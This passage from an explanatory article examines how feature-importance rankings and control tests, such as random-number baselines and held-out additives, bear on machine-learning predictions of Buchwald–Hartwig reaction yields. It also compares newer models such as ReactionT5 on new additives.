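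Other researchers' rankings of the same data only partly agree. *MetaRF*, which uses a modified random forest, also puts both NMR shifts near the top. But *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* describes a study by Dong and colleagues that applied SHAP to boosted trees and highlighted electronic descriptors of the aryl halides and ligands.

### A different mechanism from the same feature

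The Princeton group returned to the data in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). Crediting the exchange with Chuang and Keiser, they now left out each of the 22 additives in turn and predicted its yields from the other 21. They compared seven methods with two baselines: a random forest trained on random numbers, and the average yield of training reactions with the same halide, ligand and base.

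Only the random forest with chemical descriptors was significantly better than either baseline, and it improved on the random numbers by 2 to 6 percent. Żurański and colleagues say that a gain this small won't make the model more useful for prediction. The model's typical error ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the additive. In a second dataset, of 740 reactions that attach fluorine to alcohols, none of the methods was clearly better than the simple average.

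They then replaced the descriptors of one ingredient at a time with random numbers. The predictions got noticeably worse only when the additive's descriptors were replaced. The forest had apparently used the descriptors of the halides, ligands and bases mainly as labels, even though one halide descriptor had been in the original top five.

Among the additive's descriptors, the shift at carbon 3 again had the highest score, though most of the individual scores were too small to be statistically significant. In a partial dependence plot, the predicted yield was low for shifts below about 150 parts per million and rose in a step above that. When the chemists looked at the molecules, they found that most additives below the step have a hydrogen atom on carbon 3, while those above it have another group there. The shift may have mattered only because it indicated which additives had that hydrogen.

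This suggested a new mechanism. After palladium inserts into the isoxazole, the molecule could lose the hydrogen and rearrange into a different compound. The chemists added to the reaction the compound that one of the severe poisons would turn into. It severely reduced the yield, so it would be a poison if it formed. They couldn't tell whether this compound or the palladium–isoxazole combination that precedes it normally lowers the yield.

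The two papers are hard to reconcile on the direction of the effect. In the 2018 experiment, the additive with the larger shift was the one that reacted with palladium, which suggested that large shifts go with low yields. The 2021 plot shows large shifts going with high yields. The original ranking fits either direction because importance scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the yield. The 2018 experiment may still be relevant, since the isoxazole that reacted was apparently benzo[d]isoxazole, which does have a hydrogen on carbon 3.

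So the ranking twice drew attention to a useful part of the molecule but didn't identify the mechanism. The most promising feature may be whether carbon 3 carries a hydrogen, which the chemists came up with themselves.

### What each check can rule out

In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser recommend controls designed to make a model fail, because models readily exploit confounding variables and flaws in experiments. In *the logic of exclusions*, Keiser (2019) summarizes the idea behind the random-number control with the question "Does it break when you remove what matters?"

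A model can pass one of these checks and still be misleading in another way:

| Check | What passing it makes less likely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the outcomes and retrain | The method finds patterns in noise | The features may only identify the ingredients |
| Replace the features with random numbers, or remove them | The features only identify the ingredients, or add nothing | A correlated feature may be the one that matters |
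| Test on ingredients absent from the training data | The model only remembers familiar ingredients | The new ingredients may be too ordinary to be a hard test |
| Rank the features by a second method | The ranking comes from a quirk of one method | Both methods may be misled by the same data |
| Change the suspected cause in an experiment | The feature and the outcome merely occur together | The experiment may have changed something else as well |

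The first four checks need only a computer, so it makes sense to run them before any laboratory work. An experiment is most informative if it changes very little. For example, chemists could replace the hydrogen on carbon 3 with deuterium, its heavier isotope, which barely alters the rest of the molecule. Bonds to deuterium usually break more slowly, so if losing that hydrogen limits how fast the poison forms, the altered additive should do less harm.

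As in the heart-muscle study, a successful experiment wouldn't show that the ranking was a good guide unless the chemists also tested hypotheses based on low-ranked descriptors.

### Newer models and new molecules

The dataset is still a standard benchmark, and developers have continued to report results on random splits. *RxnPFN* (2026), from November, uses ten of them in one of its comparisons. A separate set of four tests holds out additives. *ReactionT5* (2025) reports both kinds of result:

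| Model | R² on random splits | Average R² on new additives |
|---|---|---|
| Original chemical descriptors | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Fingerprints (MFF) | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Yield-BERT | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| T5Chem | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| ReactionT5 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Fingerprints record which small fragments a molecule contains. The last three models are neural networks that read molecules written as text. Fingerprints slightly beat the original descriptors on random splits but did worse on new additives, so a random split is a poor way to choose between them. The average of 0.69 matches the one Estrada and colleagues got by holding out every fourth additive, so these are probably the same four tests. If so, plain labels would score 0.61, about the same as the fingerprints.

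ReactionT5 was pretrained on reactions outside this dataset, which probably explains much of its advantage on new additives. *Uni-Mol3* (2025), another pretrained model, outperformed the other models on 11 of 12 measures in tests with new additives, and its developers credit the pretraining. But better predictions from text don't give chemists a ranking of named properties to investigate.

How much descriptors from quantum-mechanical calculations improve predictions also depends on the dataset. Ismail, Landrum and Riniker (2026), in *Yield Smarter, Not Harder*, trained random forests on four reaction datasets with random splits. On the Princeton data, the average error was 3.3 percentage points with quantum-mechanical descriptors and 4.5 with fingerprints. On another dataset the errors were 7.2 and 7.4, and on the remaining two the quantum-mechanical descriptors were no better than simple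 ones. Plain labels did worst but still predicted surprisingly well. Ismail and colleagues want every study of yield prediction to include baselines that need little computation and, where the model is meant for new ingredients, tests on ingredients left out of training.

Even the ranking of the feature sets on new additives isn't settled. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* cites an earlier study by Haywood and colleagues that used support vector machines and left out one additive at a time. The models had an R² of 0.51 with fingerprints and 0.24 with quantum-mechanical descriptors, the reverse of the order in the table.

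A broader problem is that the data cover little chemistry. *RxnCLF* (2026) describes the public Buchwald–Hartwig datasets as covering a narrow, well-controlled region of possible reactions. In *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions*, Neves, Hao and colleagues (2026) combined published datasets with 11,300 new reactions, about 27,500 in total. They trained models to predict whether a reaction would yield more than 10 percent, and tested them on regions of chemistry outside the training data.

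They conclude that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. Their diversity score correlated at 0.79 with one measure of accuracy, against 0.60 for dataset size. But the comparison seems to rest on only eight datasets, and they tuned the score to this type of reaction. Dataset size also had a slightly higher rank correlation, 0.48 against 0.45. This evidence is weak, though the conclusion is plausible and fits the problems with the Princeton forest when its training data contained no severe poisons.

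Neves and colleagues also tested predictions in the laboratory, using aryl halides and amines absent from the training data. Reactions the model rated as very likely to work succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent in a baseline group the team chose partly for variety. This tests prediction more strictly than any split of old data, but it doesn't test an explanation, because the chemists changed whole molecules and reaction conditions rather than a single suspected cause.
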